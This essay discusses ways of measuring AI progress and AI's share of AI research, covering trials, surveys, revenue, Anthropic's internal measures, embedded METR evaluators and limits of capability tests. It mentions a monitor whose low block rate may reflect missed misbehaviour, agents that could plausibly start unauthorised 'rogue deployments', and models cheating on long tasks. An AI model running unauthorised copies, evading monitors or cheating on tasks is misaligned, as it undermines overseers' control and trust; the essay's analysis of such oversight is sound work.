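
A chart beside the headline figure, such as Nguyen and Fithian's plot of task difficulty against human time, can reveal problems that a range does not show. A similar chart for an index could show how far a model's score on each benchmark lies above or below the predicted score. If a developer had trained a model for two of the tests, its scores on those two would probably stand out.

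### Trials, surveys and revenue

In a randomised trial of AI tools, people list the tasks they plan to do, and researchers randomly choose which of those tasks can be done with AI. The trial measures time saved, which is closer to what an employer cares about than a test score. Someone could still produce an impressive result by choosing tasks that suit the tool.

The number of tasks a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose task times typically vary by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. A trial would then need about 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in speed, but only about 42 for a doubling of speed. Larger effects are therefore easier to detect, except that people then refuse to work without AI, as METR found. A trial also takes months, and the tools may be out of date by the time it ends.

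Surveys are much faster. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. METR noted in its review of that month's risk report that the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. Employees can also give any answer they like, and small changes in wording can lead them to answer a different question.

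It is also hard to estimate how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic's estimate that AI's help to staff would have to grow about tenfold for overall progress to double. Its own guess is that people working about five times as fast would be enough. By that guess, a fourfold productivity gain would come close to doubling progress, but by Anthropic's estimate it would fall far short.

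Counting output doesn't rely on employees' impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job, but calculates that AI coding tools alone more than doubled researchers' output. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other METR staff disagree with the conclusion. In a simple model where code and other work matter equally and multiply together, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If half the new code is padding, research only doubles. Rewarding staff for merging code would probably lead to more padding.

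Revenue is harder to inflate because customers have to pay, but it depends on prices, marketing and competition as well as on what the models can do. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. Some of that growth may have come at OpenAI's expense, so Todd asks what will happen once Anthropic has most of the market.

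The growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does. If one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows by a factor of 3.7 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third. Revenue figures are easy to collect and never saturate, but readers need them for each company to tell whether any company's growth is accelerating.

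### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

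IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, to measure AI's role in its research, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous on none.

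With 15,000 tasks, random sampling error is less than a percentage point, but errors by the grader could matter far more. If the grader wrongly counted one in ten of the tasks Claude didn't lead as led by Claude, the true share would be about 18%. The rise since February may also exaggerate the change in ability, because many tasks could have been just below the line between collaborating and leading, where a small improvement would move them all across at once. People could check the grader by regrading a random sample of tasks, and publishing the share at every level would show how many tasks are close to a line.

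The oversight figures are also hard to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. That rate could be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most misbehaviour. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. The figures for computing power cover a single week in July. Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less computing power than training, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean little effort.

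*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends using them together. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI's work were rising too. The paper describes headcount and the distribution of computing power as fairly easy to track, while randomised trials and reviews of past oversight failures take much more work. Because some figures are commercially sensitive, it suggests that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but hide a single company that was moving much faster than the others.

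### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The public can't check an internal measure without someone who has seen the data. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

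Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators who have the right expertise, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, among others.

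METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. This conclusion depends on the companies' security as much as on their models, so it couldn't have come from a capability index.

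Access changed at least one estimate in METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models to the AECI trend raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. That is about 1,100 working hours, which is modest for such an important question. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

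A company can still influence the result by deciding which records to show and which questions to answer quickly. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its language without being asked. Because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence, readers also have to trust METR's judgement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, quoted in EconoTimes, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If two teams examined the same company separately, outsiders could at least see whether they agreed.

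Even a careful finding can lose its caveats when others report it. AP (2026) summarised METR's result as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

Embedded evaluators can ask new questions as the models change, so their evaluations can't saturate the way a benchmark does. But each assessment describes one company at one time, so someone has to keep repeating it.

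### When no test can rule out an ability

A high score shows that a model has an ability. Showing that it lacks one is harder, because the test must contain tasks that the model would fail even with the best tools and prompts. Such tasks are becoming scarce. CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce published research. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the most it could measure without new tasks.

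Measuring how long people take on longer tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's 2025 study combined. The work also requires specialists. Understanding AI describes an eight-hour task in METR's collection that requires writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies. At $300 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost almost a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Only about half of the attempts at METR's main task collection succeeded, so timing two successful attempts per task could take about twice as many hours.

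Models improve while a team builds the test. At METR's latest doubling time of 89 days, a 50% horizon of 12 hours becomes 32 hours in about four months, so a team that needed six months would finish after models could already do half of the test. For models to solve only half the tasks a year later, the tasks would need a typical length of about 200 hours, and two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take about 20,000 hours.

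A model that fails 50 out of 50 independent tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 6% on such tasks. At that rate, an attacker who can try 50 times and recognise a success would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Better prompts or tools could raise the success rate further.

When no affordable test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company can no longer use test results to argue that the model is safe because it is weak. A cautious company would then have to plan as if the model had the ability, even though the lack of such a test isn't evidence that it does, and show that its safeguards would work against such a model. Unsolved research problems can provide some new tasks without human timings, and testers can give several models the same problems on the same day, before any solution leaks. These problems are only a partial substitute, because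 a problem experts haven't solved may be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

### Reading a model announcement

Claude Fable 5.2's release in November 2026 provides a useful example, with figures from both Anthropic and outside testers.

| Figure | Comparison to demand | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of 174 | The previous record of 169 from the same edition of the index, with ranges for both | The model is among the best on mostly technical tests |
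| Date of that score | The 164 to 174 that the existing trend gives for that date | Progress was at the fast end of what the trend predicted |
| Artificial Analysis score of 65 | GPT-6 Astra's 57 on nearly the same version | The model ranks above Astra on those nine tests |
| $26.54 and 45 minutes per task | Rivals' scores with the same budget | The model can reach that score if the customer accepts the price and the wait |
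| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | How many attempts it took and how much people helped | The model can do such work at least once |
| Epoch's trial on its own work | An employee's work on the same assignments | The model still needs someone to check its work on such assignments |

Choosing the right figure to compare a score with matters as much as finding the score. Earlier coverage of GPT-6 Astra put its ECI score at 166. A reader who compared that with Fable 5.2's 174 would think Fable 5.2 led by eight points instead of five.

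Readers should also look for figures that companies have less reason to advertise. A model's score on questions written after its training would show whether leaked answers had raised its other scores. People who want to look up facts need to know how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". For long tasks, testers should report how many runs involved cheating and what the score is under each way of counting those runs.

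If a developer reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the reader should ask which tests the model failed, how many attempts it had, and whether the tester used settings at least as strong as those used for the advertised scores. A clear failure under those conditions supports the claim for tasks of that kind. If the model passed nearly every test, the claim needs other evidence, and the description of the safeguards deserves more attention than the scores.
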